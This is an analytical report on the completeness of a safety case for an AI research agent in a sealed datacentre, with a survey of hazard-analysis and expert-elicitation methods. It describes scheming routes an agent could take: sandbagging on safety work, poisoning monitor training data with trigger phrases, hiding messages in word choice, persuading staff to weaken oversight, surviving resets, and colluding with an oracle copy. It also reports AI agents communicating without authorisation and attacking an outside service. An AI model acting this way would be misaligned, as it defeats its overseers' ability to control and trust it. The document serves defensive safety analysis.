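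The reset also looks weaker after the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI rebuilt its software service, the messages disappeared, but the agents that built the next message board came from a model OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during that training. The same could happen in the datacentre if the developers wipe the machines but keep the results of the agent's training. The agent could then start its next run knowing more about how to get out of the datacentre.

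## Harms that the three categories may miss

Buhl and colleagues briefly describe the three threat models as the agent producing false research papers, getting malware out with the information that developers extract, and escaping from the datacentre. This wording doesn't fit every harm. Widening a word or two would cover some of the missing ones, but others fall outside all three categories. A few are left out on purpose, because the sketch covers them elsewhere or leaves them to other safety arguments.

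### Papers that do harm without being false

Suppose the developers ask how to train a model so that switching off one part removes one body of knowledge. The agent finds a good method and correctly reports in its paper that the same method can remove a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. The company publishes the paper, and people start using the method to remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public.

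The paper is true and its readers understood it, so none of the three categories applies. The datacentre's checks would not stop it either. The checker tests whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative about the original question, and this paper would pass both tests. The error rate ε counts incorrect answers, so an agent with an error rate of zero could still write it. In the argument from bad actions, Z, the number of bad actions needed, would be 0, and the chance of at least zero bad actions is 100%.

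The proposal restricts the agent to questions about AI research, which excludes recipes for biological weapons. But a true result about AI can also do serious damage, for example if it makes the company's next model much more capable before anybody knows how to control it. If one true paper in 2,000 were dangerous in this way, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs would be about 39%. The rate of one in 2,000 is invented, but making the agent more honest would not lower the real rate. The main protection is for staff to choose the questions carefully and limit who reads the answers.

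Staff may also loosen their safeguards because of a paper the agent writes. Suppose the agent studies the datacentre's efficiency, reports that the debates about its own actions used a fifth of the computing time over the last 300 runs and caught nothing serious, and recommends debating only one action in ten. The staff agree. The figures are correct, but an agent that behaves well only while the debates continue would produce the same record.

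Buhl and colleagues treat persuasion as a risk from the oracle, but a research paper is also an attempt to persuade, and this one leaves its readers with a false belief about whether they need the debates. It would count as research sabotage if "false" were widened to "misleading". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) already uses "research sabotage" this broadly. Its examples include manipulating a researcher's decisions about safety protocols and leaving negative findings out of a safety report. Developers could also refuse any paper that makes recommendations about their own safeguards. How much safety to give up for speed is a value judgement, and the proposal excludes questions that depend on value judgements.

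An agent that withholds effort can still write a true paper, provided it doesn't present a half-hearted attempt as its best. For example, it could truthfully report that it built a monitor that catches 60% of deceptive behaviour, even if it could have built a better one. If it holds back on every safety question and works properly on all the others, the company's models will improve faster than its safeguards.

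Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls this diffuse sandbagging. Its examples include needlessly inefficient code and time spent on unpromising ideas, neither of which has to make a paper false. Anthropic thought selective sandbagging by Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 put the figure at four times. At that rate, a safeguard planned for three months would take a year.

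The debates during the run may catch withheld effort better than the checks on the finished paper. But the judge depends on the opposing copy to point out a better step, and that copy may be holding back too. The sketch can't yet rule out this exploration hacking.

### Files that are neither papers nor code

If the developers ask the agent for 50,000 examples to train a monitor, it could include a few hundred that teach the monitor to ignore any message containing a certain phrase. A malware scan would find nothing, because the examples are data. A trained model with a hidden behaviour raises the same problem. Both cases fit the second category only if "malicious code" is broadened to something like "harmful files".

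Anthropic treats the poisoning of training data as a separate pathway. One reason it gives for reassurance about Opus 4 is that effective poisoning would take much more data than the model can produce in a single transcript, so an isolated lapse would not be enough. This reasoning doesn't apply in the datacentre, where the agent has 12 hours and all the machines to produce a dataset.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, adds that data for corrupting a monitor is much easier to create than data for giving a new model a consistent hidden goal. Companies also usually review the data for monitors less strictly. Anthropic thinks it would be harder for the model to write the program that generates the corrupting data without being detected by Anthropic's monitoring. The datacentre would have to rely on its debates to detect this.

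The agent could also leak secrets. To answer a question about training, it may need to know the company's unpublished methods. It could then hide a description of them in its paper, for instance by choosing between synonyms according to a code. If the company publishes the paper, an outsider who knows the code could read the description. All three categories miss this leak because the paper is true, it contains no software, and the weights have not moved.

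In 2025, Anthropic rated leaks as the only pathway to harm that would require both few bad actions and little skill, and the one it was least able to rule out. In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 110 attempts after coming across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. Anthropic also considered leaks further from catastrophe than its other pathways, because they would mainly damage its own competitive position.

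A leak from the datacentre would be harder still, because a paper's first readers are staff who are allowed to know the secrets, and somebody would have to pass the paper on. Keeping papers inside the company would prevent most leaks, but not one that gives the oracle information it shouldn't have.

### An attack from inside the building

If somebody has left a network cable connected, the agent could use it to break into a hospital's computers. It could do this without moving its weights out of the datacentre, and without anyone carrying an output out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in much the same way, also without moving any weights.

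Taken literally, "the agent escaping from the datacentre" does not describe this attack. A developer could reply that the attack is impossible if the datacentre is isolated, and that a separate argument covers the isolation. That is reasonable if the argument exists, but Buhl and colleagues only assume that security is sufficient. The alternative is to widen the third category to include anything the agent does outside the datacentre without using an output.

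A limit on outgoing data protects the weights because they are so large, but it would do very little against a break-in that needs only a few kilobytes of commands.

### Steps towards a later harm

Some of the agent's actions would harm nobody outside the datacentre but would make later harm easier.

Staff might show every paper to the oracle and ask what to do with it. The agent could word a passage so that the oracle, a copy of the same model, recognises it as a request for support and recommends the paper more strongly than it deserves. The agent could also leave a similar passage for a later run, which would read it if staff supplied the paper as background. Or it could hide files in a part of a machine that the reset doesn't wipe, and continue the same plan the next day.

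*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six reviewers' examination of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers distinguished *precursor pathways*, in which a model weakens defences that a later model then exploits, from *harm-materialisation pathways*, in which a model causes the harm directly. A list of routes out of the datacentre can be complete even if it omits precursors, because any harm they enable must still leave by one of those routes.

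On that reading, the three categories as worded cover interference with the reset and coordination between runs, if the eventual harm is a false paper, malware or an escape. But the argument from bad actions applies to only one run at a time, so it fails if several runs can work together.

Coordination with the oracle is different because the oracle has its own ways to do harm. If the agent's paper prompts the oracle to blackmail a researcher, the blackmail is not in any of the agent's three categories. A developer would have to cover it in the separate argument about the two copies together.

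Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a failed reset is a rogue internal deployment that persists. Anthropic counts a rogue copy that lasts less than a few days as targeted sabotage of research. A copy that ran outside the debates for the rest of a 12-hour run would therefore not need a separate category, but one that survived the reset would.

### Mistakes, overreliance and misuse

Research sabotage already covers honest mistakes that make a paper false and bugs that give staff wrong results, because the worst-case assumption applies whatever the agent's motive. But the agent could also write a useful program with an unintended bug that crashes every machine once the company installs it everywhere. The paper's results would be right and the code wouldn't be malicious, so the three categories would cover this case only if "malicious code" were widened to "harmful code".

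Ordinary software has already caused damage on this scale. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. In July 2024, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident, so only the CrowdStrike incident meets their threshold. In both cases, a single accepted change was enough to cause the damage, so Z is 1 for harm of this kind.

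Anthropic's threat models have differed on whether to include mistakes. Its February 2026 threat model for Opus 4.6 included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Two months later, its threat model for Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes" but still included harmful side effects of misaligned actions.

Overreliance builds up over many papers. Staff might read the first fifty closely, find them excellent and start reading only the summaries. A year later, the people who could have spotted a serious error would be out of practice. A false paper would still fall under the first category, but staff would act on it sooner and catch it later than the safety case assumed. Buhl and colleagues mention overreliance only for the oracle, although the agent's papers could cause it just as easily.

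The sketch excludes misuse by design. For example, an employee could ask the agent a reasonable-looking question about the weaknesses of monitors and sell the true answer to criminals. An alignment safety case concerns harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative, and Anthropic similarly leaves out cases where people's intentional harmful actions play a central role. A mixed case is harder to exclude. If the agent guesses what the employee wants and volunteers extra help, both are responsible, and two safety cases that each cover only one of them could both miss the harm.

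### How the published lists compare

Anthropic's list of pathways shrank from nine in the 2025 report on Opus 4 to eight in the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, which dropped leaks, and then to six in the April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. The April report left out the two pathways that depend on other organisations using the model, because Anthropic had not released it for general use.

The table places each pathway in the three categories. It also gives Anthropic's ratings for Opus 4, which cover how often the model would have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe and how difficult the hardest step would be.

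| Pathway | Reports | How often; how difficult | Place in the three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | All three | High; low | Research sabotage, if widened beyond false papers |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | All three | Low; high | Research sabotage |
| Code backdoors that help later models | All three | Low; high | Malicious code attack |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | All three | Moderate; moderate | Malicious code attack, if widened to data |
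| Leaks that sabotage the developer | 2025 only | Low; low | None |
| Self-exfiltration and independent operation | All three | Low; high | Self-exfiltration |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | All three | Moderate; high | Self-exfiltration if the copy leaves the datacentre; otherwise none |
| Sabotage of research at other AI companies | 2025 and February 2026 | Varied | Any of the three, at another company |
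| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | 2025 and February 2026 | High; moderate | Research sabotage, if widened to persuasive papers |

Only three of the nine pathways fit a category without adjustment or condition. This is weaker evidence against the three-way division than it appears, because Anthropic was describing a very different setting. Its models work on shared company systems, often with access to internal documents and code, and outside customers use them too. An agent in an offline datacentre has one employer and hands over a file twice a day. Asking which pathways would still work in the offline datacentre helps to find the real gaps.

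The two pathways involving other organisations would disappear, because nobody outside the company can use the agent. They might return if the company shared its papers with a government. A rogue deployment would be much harder without access to the company's other machines, and the reset should end any rogue deployment inside the datacentre. Leaks would still be possible, but only through a paper, and they would have to get past its first readers.

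Diffuse sandbagging and data poisoning are the clearest gaps in the original wording. Both would work almost as well as before, since they do their damage through work that the developers requested. Anthropic rates sandbagging as needing to happen often, and the reset does little to prevent that. An agent that consistently disliked safety research would hold back in every run without having to remember the last one.

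Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case mainly argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and an understanding of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. This type of argument doesn't need to list every route to harm, but it fails for any route that requires neither ability. For example, a model could write a paper whose findings are true but dangerous, or introduce a bug by mistake. The external reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant the safety case to cover mistakes, or human misuse combined with scheming.

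Every list also has a limited scope, whatever its headings. The research organisation METR notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic's report does not aim to cover politically biased content or help for novices in producing biological weapons. A report on sabotage can reasonably leave these out. Buhl and colleagues have less freedom to do so because they claim completeness for everything relevant to unacceptable outcomes.

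### A wording that would cover the hard cases

Fairly small changes to the three descriptions would bring in all of these cases.

| Original wording | Wider wording |
|---|---|
| The agent produces a false research paper | The research in one or more outputs leads people or other AI systems to cause serious harm |
| Malware leaves with the extracted information | Anything else in one or more outputs causes serious harm, including code, data, weights and hidden messages |
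| The agent escapes from the datacentre | The agent gets out, or acts on the outside world, by any means other than an output |

Dropping the word "false" extends the categories to papers that are true but dangerous, persuasive papers and misuse. The phrase "one or more outputs" covers withheld effort, overreliance and plans that span several runs, and "other AI systems" includes the oracle. The result is close to the three broad categories of legitimate outputs, illegitimate outputs and everything else, so it loses most of the precision that the narrower labels added.

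The loss is smallest for the third category, self-exfiltration. A team that checks a datacentre for connections and stray signals already looks for every way out, whatever the agent might send. It would lose only the argument based on the size of the weights.

The second category becomes harder to check because there is no equivalent of a virus scan for poisoned datasets. Allowing only plain text out of the datacentre would block code, datasets and models, but not messages hidden in the choice of words. Having a person rewrite the paper would destroy most of those messages.

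The change to the first category has the largest drawback, because debate training is meant only to limit incorrect answers. If the category covers every harmful paper, judges have to predict what people will do with a correct one, which involves the kind of value judgement the proposal avoids. The first three key claims would then not support a large part of the fourth. If harm is counted over several outputs, a calculation for a single run is also no longer enough, and the developer would need evidence about how errors in different runs are related.

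A less demanding option is to widen "false" only to "misleading". That would cover the persuasive paper and most withheld effort, since both leave staff believing something untrue. The developer would then list dangerous true papers and misuse as exclusions, and handle them with rules on which questions staff may ask and who may read the answers. Debate training would still have to get better at catching misleading statements, and the completeness claim would hold only for harms outside the exclusions.

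## Structured methods for finding failure modes

A developer can find gaps in the three categories by thinking up awkward cases, such as a paper that is true but dangerous. But the developer won't know when to stop, and another team would think up different cases. Older industries use procedures that specify what an analyst should examine next and produce a record that others can check. Buhl and colleagues propose to support their completeness claim with threat modelling but do not choose a procedure for it.

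### Four older methods

A *fault tree* starts from a known bad event, and the analyst works backwards to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. If the event is that staff rely on a false paper, the tree gives two minimal combinations of causes: the paper is false and the checker misses the error, or the paper is false and staff skip the check. Fault trees handle combinations well, but analysts can use them only for events that somebody has already thought of. An event tree runs the other way, from a trigger to its possible consequences.

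*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, which in the datacentre would include the disks, the checker and the door locks. For each part, the analyst lists how it could fail, why, and with what effect. The analyst scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. Because the analyst considers one failure at a time, FMEA tends to miss harm that requires two failures together and harm that occurs when every part works as designed.

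In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team of five or six people goes through a design and asks how each part could deviate from what the designers intended. Guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" prompt the questions. "More output than intended" would quickly lead the team to consider a size limit on exported files. HAZOP is weaker when the intention itself is wrong. For example, if the designers intend the reset to delete all records, the team would not count the loss of evidence of an attack as a deviation.

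Security specialists use *attack trees*, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. They resemble fault trees, but the attacker's goal is at the top and the ways to achieve it are underneath. A tree for getting the agent's weights out would branch into the agent's outputs, forgotten network connections and people who could carry a disk. Attack trees leave out accidents. They also leave out any goal that the analyst doesn't attribute to the attacker, which is a drawback when nobody knows the agent's goals.

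### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for accidents that can happen without any component failing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs carried sensors to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers could have expected, but the software requirements did not mention them. Every component worked as its designers had specified, but the software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

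STPA therefore focuses on who controls what and how a command could be wrong in the circumstances. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, draws the control relationships, looks for unsafe commands and then works out what could cause them. Buhl and colleagues do not use STPA, so the datacentre analysis below is only an illustration, and fills in details they leave open.

A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the datacentre, the losses might be serious harm to people, theft or escape of the weights, and failure to get useful research. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. At a nuclear plant, for example, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because the operators can control it, while the wind is a surrounding condition that they can't control.

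Four hazards are enough for this example:

- H1: work from one run influences a later run.
- H2: staff have a paper whose reliability they cannot establish.
- H3: the agent can affect outside machines without using an output.
- H4: the agent makes more errors in a run than the safety case allows.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage. They also advise against naming broken parts, because an analyst who starts with "disk failure" may overlook other ways to reach the same state.

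The analyst next draws a control structure. Commands go down, and information about their effects comes back up. Suppose staff give the reset command to a program that wipes the machines:

```
Company managers
   ↓ rules, deadlines            ↑ progress reports
Datacentre staff
   ↓ reset command               ↑ "reset complete"
Reset program
   ↓ wipe and reload             ↑ status of each machine
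Machines used by the agent
```

This diagram already shows a weakness. The only way staff learn that the reset has worked is through a chain of reports that starts with the machines, and the agent has just had 12 hours to use those machines however it liked.

### Four questions about the reset

For every command on the diagram, the analyst asks how a hazard could arise if the command is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. The intended command here is "reset everything after the run".

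| Problem with the command | What could happen | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The next run starts with files left by the last one | H1 |
| Given but harmful | The reset deletes records that staff need to check a suspicious paper | H2 |
| Given but harmful | The reset restores an older version of the model and undoes corrections made by continued training | H4 |
| Too early | The run ends before the agent finishes testing its results, and staff take out an incomplete paper | H2 |
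| Too late | The agent goes on working and takes more actions than the safety case assumes | H4 |
| In the wrong order | Staff send the next question before the reset, and one run covers two questions | H1 |
| Stops too soon | The wipe ends before it reaches every machine | H1 |

The question about duration applies only to actions that last. Pressing a reset button has no meaningful duration, but the wipe that follows does. An analyst who treats the whole reset as instantaneous must therefore identify an unfinished wipe later, as a correct command that the machines did not carry out properly.

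A reset that takes too long would mainly delay the research, but it also gives staff a reason to skip the reset when they are busy.

### From unsafe actions to causes

The analyst then writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a person or program might act unsafely: a physical failure, a bad procedure, a bad instruction from someone else, or a false belief about the state of the system. For the case in which nobody gives the reset command, these could lead to the following scenarios:

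- The control computer loses power.
- The written procedure covers only runs that end normally, and this one crashed.
- A manager tells staff to skip the reset because the next paper is due in the morning.
- Staff see an old "reset complete" message and think they have already done it.

The analyst must also ask why a correct command might not work. For example, a machine could be away for repair during the wipe and return with its old files still on it.

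Leveson and Thomas recommend that the analyst also consider whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw, so that the analysis covers security as well as accidents. In the datacentre, the obvious adversary is the agent. The old message might still be on the screen because of a bug, or because the agent arranged for it to be there. A developer who considers only the bug might fix the display and continue to trust what it shows.

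Beginners often get stuck when building scenarios because the possible causes are so varied. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

Each unsafe action can become a safety requirement. One might forbid sending the next question until a person has confirmed, without relying on the machines' own reports, that every machine is clean. Another might require staff to copy the records before the reset. But records that leave the datacentre are another output and could carry malicious code or hidden messages, so the analyst would have to add "copy the records" to the diagram and ask the four questions again.

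### What the reset analysis adds

The three categories directly suggest only one of the table's seven entries, the incomplete paper, which may be false. Four others (the missing reset, the late reset, the question sent too soon and the unfinished wipe) are specific ways for staff to depart from the procedure or for the agent to interfere with the reset. Buhl and colleagues already list both problems as defeaters, but too generally for staff to know what to check.

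The remaining two entries are new, and in both the reset works as intended. Deleting everything prevents the agent from passing files to its next run, but it also destroys evidence. Undone corrections are more serious because continued training conflicts with the reset, which Buhl and colleagues want to apply to the agent as well as the machines. If the reset removes the effects of that training, the agent may repeat mistakes that the judges have already caught, but if it leaves them in place, the agent may also keep whatever else it learned during the run.

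Neither entry adds a fourth route out of the datacentre. But Buhl and colleagues claim to have identified all relevant *failure modes*, and a reset that undoes safety training seems relevant enough to include.

The reset analysis would not identify the true but dangerous paper, because the reset is unrelated to it. The analyst would find that paper by asking the same questions about the decision to release a paper, since those questions cover any harmful release, whether the paper's claims are true or false.

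STPA is less likely to find a signal hidden in the building's electricity use. Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. The agent's effect on the electricity supply is neither a command nor a report, so it would probably not appear in the control structure. A developer would need a separate physical inspection to find physical channels like this.

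### STPA on a published AI safety case

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published earlier that year. The sketch concerns an untrusted AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company. Unlike the agent in the offline datacentre, it can use the web and works with the company's sensitive code. Other AI models and a human auditor check its work. Benjamin Hilton, a co-author of the datacentre proposal, supervised Mylius's project.

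The analysis covers only the agent's use, not the earlier design and testing of the safeguards. Mylius lists six losses, including lost productivity and legal trouble, and examines one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The paper assumes that an earlier threat model has identified 18 hazards. It lists four, which concern ways for the agent to leak sensitive data or prepare to do so, and examines one.

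The 18 hazards are therefore an input to the study, so their number does not show how many hazards STPA can find. It is also more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

From the control structure, Mylius derived several unsafe actions for each command and selected four to examine in detail. The selection was meant to show a variety of causes, and Mylius does not claim that these four matter most. The causes include:

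- human: the designers assume that the agent cannot manipulate the auditor;
- organisational: security staff lack the authority to shut the agent down when research managers object;
- operational: research deadlines conflict with the security rules;
- technical: a bug prevents the agent's memory from being properly erased;
- feedback: nothing confirms that the memory reset worked.

The last two resemble the problems with the datacentre's reset. The organisational cause is perhaps the most useful, because a team that studies only the model would probably miss it. Such a team might test whether an alarm goes off, but not whether the person who hears it is allowed to stop the work.

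Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The study makes this plausible but doesn't test it. Nobody analysed the same system without STPA for comparison, and Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

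Mylius also discusses the objections that STPA is subjective, needs expertise that AI companies may lack, and takes a lot of time. On the time required, the paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the company had done it at the start.

### How much different methods find

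Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. The independent evidence is more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three teams. The teams analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance, and each team used a different method on each system. They had to find safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to prevent an accident. The averages were:

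| Method | Share of requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took about a third longer than fault trees. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they show how the reported requirements were divided among the methods. Nobody had a complete list of the real requirements, so the share of them that each method found is unknown. The second column has the same limit, because a type that all three teams missed would not count against any of them. Each method also produced only three team results, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

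STPA had no clear advantage over FMEA in a study of a car's collision avoidance system (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). One analyst used FMEA and found 21 failure modes, and another used STPA and found 22 hazards in roughly the same time. Sulaman and colleagues judged the results similar, but a difference in the analysts' experience could have hidden a real difference between the methods.

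Checking a method's findings against real incidents can reveal failures that every method misses, which comparing methods with each other can't do. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the findings of two hospital teams with incidents that staff had reported. The teams had used FMEA to study how their hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure.

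The teams understood the process, since a researcher who followed staff on the wards observed the same main steps that they had mapped. But they failed to list one of the most obvious failures, which is that nobody gives the dose. An analyst using STPA would have had to ask what happens in that case, and a HAZOP team would have reached the same question through the guide word "no". This is a good argument for fixed questions, although nobody tested either method on this process.

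Results also depend on who takes part. At a UK radiotherapy centre described in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator drew up 34 failure modes and sent them to the team for scoring. For half of them, team members' scores for severity, frequency or detectability differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. At the meeting that followed, the team removed two failure modes and added four that the facilitator had left out, making a final list of 36.

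None of these studies involved a system that might deliberately hide its failures. A hospital team can check incident reports to find what it missed, but successful sabotage in the datacentre may never produce a report.

### What "systematic" guarantees

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete". Somebody either gives a command or doesn't, and a command they give can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. A table of 24 commands against the four types has 96 cells, and a reviewer can see whether any are blank. A list from a brainstorming session gives the reviewer no comparable way to see what the team skipped.

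A full table shows that somebody considered every cell, but not that they found every hazard. An analyst may write "no hazard" because they didn't think of the harmful possibility, and this is more likely if the agent is better than the analyst at finding weaknesses.

The guarantee also covers only one part of the analysis. Mylius suggests building a safety case directly from STPA: the system is safe if none of the losses occurs, no loss occurs if the developer prevents the hazards, and so on down to the individual causes. Each step relies on a list, so each needs its own claim that the list is complete. The four questions support that claim only for the types of unsafe action, and the analyst could still have missed a loss, hazard or command. The list of causes has no natural end, because there is always another possible reason why staff might skip a reset.

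Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose that a developer could use risk models as evidence that it has identified all key hazards. They break risks down by attacker, target and method of attack, then model only the most relevant combinations because there are too many to model them all. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the developer judges which combinations are relevant. A developer using this method for the datacentre would have to justify every combination it left out, as well as the models it built.

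The table can also be completely filled in and still miss failures, because the diagram it is based on doesn't match the real system. If a contractor can reach the cooling system's computer from outside and nobody draws that connection, no cell will cover it. OpenAI's agents used a service for installing software as a message board. An analyst who had drawn that service only as a source of software could have answered every question about it without considering messages between agents.

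A developer should therefore check the diagram against the actual datacentre. Someone who did not draw it could trace the cables, watch a real reset from start to finish and ask the night staff what they do when a run crashes. Shebl and colleagues similarly conclude that FMEA teams probably need sources of information beyond their own knowledge and experience. In their study, the missed doses were already in the hospitals' incident database.

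## What expert input adds and what experts overlook

Even with a structured method, people can report only the threats that occur to them. Buhl and colleagues support their completeness claim with "threat modelling supported by expert input" but don't explain what the experts would do. An appendix to their sketch lists expert surveys as one type of evidence a safety case can use. A developer could ask thirty experts whether the three threat models cover everything, or ask each of them to list every way the datacentre could cause serious harm. Both count as expert input, but the lists are far more likely to reveal a threat that the three models miss.

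### Which experts, and what each can test

Only one of the five premises behind the three-way division, the split between legitimate and illegitimate outputs, can be judged without an expert. The other four cover subjects as different as cabling and how people read research papers, so no single profession can judge them all.

| Expert | Premise they can test | A question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Network and hardware security engineers | Whatever leaves is an output or the agent itself | Could the cooling system or a repair laptop carry data out? |
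| Insider threat specialists, who study employees that steal from or sabotage their employer | The agent affects the world only through what leaves | Whom could the agent persuade or deceive, and what can that person reach? |
| Research integrity investigators | A legitimate output does harm only by being a false paper | How do dishonest authors mislead readers without a false sentence? |
| Machine learning researchers | An illegitimate output does harm only by being malicious code | Could a dataset or a trained model do as much damage? |
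| Safety engineers | None alone; they test whether the threats can be treated separately | Which tolerable failures become intolerable together? |

Security engineers assessing an offline datacentre would miss a lot on their own. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as wrong access settings. Some AI failures, by contrast, emerge only in rare situations, and testers often don't know how to look for them. The paper recommends adding AI specialists to existing security teams. For example, a security engineer might scan a file of model weights, find no malware and approve it, while a machine learning researcher would ask what the model had learned. But the researcher might not know that the program converting the files can be attacked.

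Insider threat specialists are useful because the agent resembles a trusted employee with bad intentions. But they are used to looking for debts, grievances and odd working hours, which an agent doesn't have.

Nobody has long experience of a slightly superhuman agent in a sealed building, so all of these experts would be reasoning partly by analogy.

### Asking experts separately, then together

Experts should write their lists alone before any discussion. Once one person has talked about malware, the others will think about malware too, and a junior engineer with an unusual idea about the power supply may keep quiet. A coordinator then merges the lists, removes the names and sends the combined list back. The experts add anything it brings to mind, discuss unclear items and revise their answers in private.

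The *Delphi method* is an established procedure that the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. In rough outline, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a moderator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing much. Because the experts never have to meet, the most senior person can't dominate the discussion.

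The *IDEA protocol* is a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses why they differ. The discussion isn't meant to force agreement. Each expert then gives a private second estimate, and the coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically. Suppose one expert gives a false paper a 1% chance of passing the checks and another gives it 20%. They may discover that one assumed a person reads every paper in full and the other assumed that only the checker does. The coordinator can then clarify the question before the second round.

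Murray and colleagues use IDEA to estimate AI risks because there is little data on actual harm. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range, which is sensible if the ranges reflect the experts' actual uncertainty, but they are often too narrow. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

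The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to account for such overconfidence. Experts first give ranges for test questions whose answers the coordinator already knows. If an expert gives twenty 90% ranges, about eighteen should contain the true value. Experts get more weight if their ranges are right about as often as they should be and are narrow enough to be informative. An expert whose ranges miss too often can receive zero weight.

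Cooke's weighting works for probability estimates but not for lists of routes to harm. If one expert in ten suggests that the agent could send a signal through the power supply, averaging the answers is meaningless because the route is either possible or not. That expert might also be bad at estimating probabilities and get a weight of zero, so the suggestion would be lost. Delphi and IDEA adapt better because their private first round works equally well for lists. But the coordinator should not aim for agreement. An unusual route should stay on the list until somebody gives a written reason why it can't happen.

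A developer can test how well experts find flaws. Software testers sometimes plant known faults in a program and count how many the reviewers catch. A developer could hide ten flaws in the plans of an imaginary datacentre and ask a team of experts to find them. If the team found six, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, but that estimate would apply only to the kinds of flaw that somebody already knew how to plant.

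The list should also come before any probabilities. The economist Pedro Bordalo and co-authors developed a model of memory, supported by their experiments, that explains why people overestimate the likelihood of rare events when reminded of them and neglect them otherwise. An expert who has just spent an hour discussing signals in the power supply will probably overestimate how likely they are. Murray and colleagues build their scenarios first and attach numbers afterwards.

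Experts also need time. In *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, radiotherapy staff had little time for discussion and mainly listed common failures from routine practice. A developer who invites experts for an afternoon can expect to hear about problems it probably already knows about, such as forgotten cables and infected USB sticks.

### The car that won't start

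Experts who see somebody else's list first tend not to notice what is missing from it. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a set of experiments in which students received a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches.

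Other students got a diagram with three of the six branches removed: the starting system, the ignition and mischief. People who saw the full diagram assigned 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1% of failures to those branches, and 7.8% to "all other problems". If the students with the shortened diagram had noticed the gap, they should have assigned the sum of these, 46.8%, to "all other problems", but they assigned it 14%.

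| Group | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing had been forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
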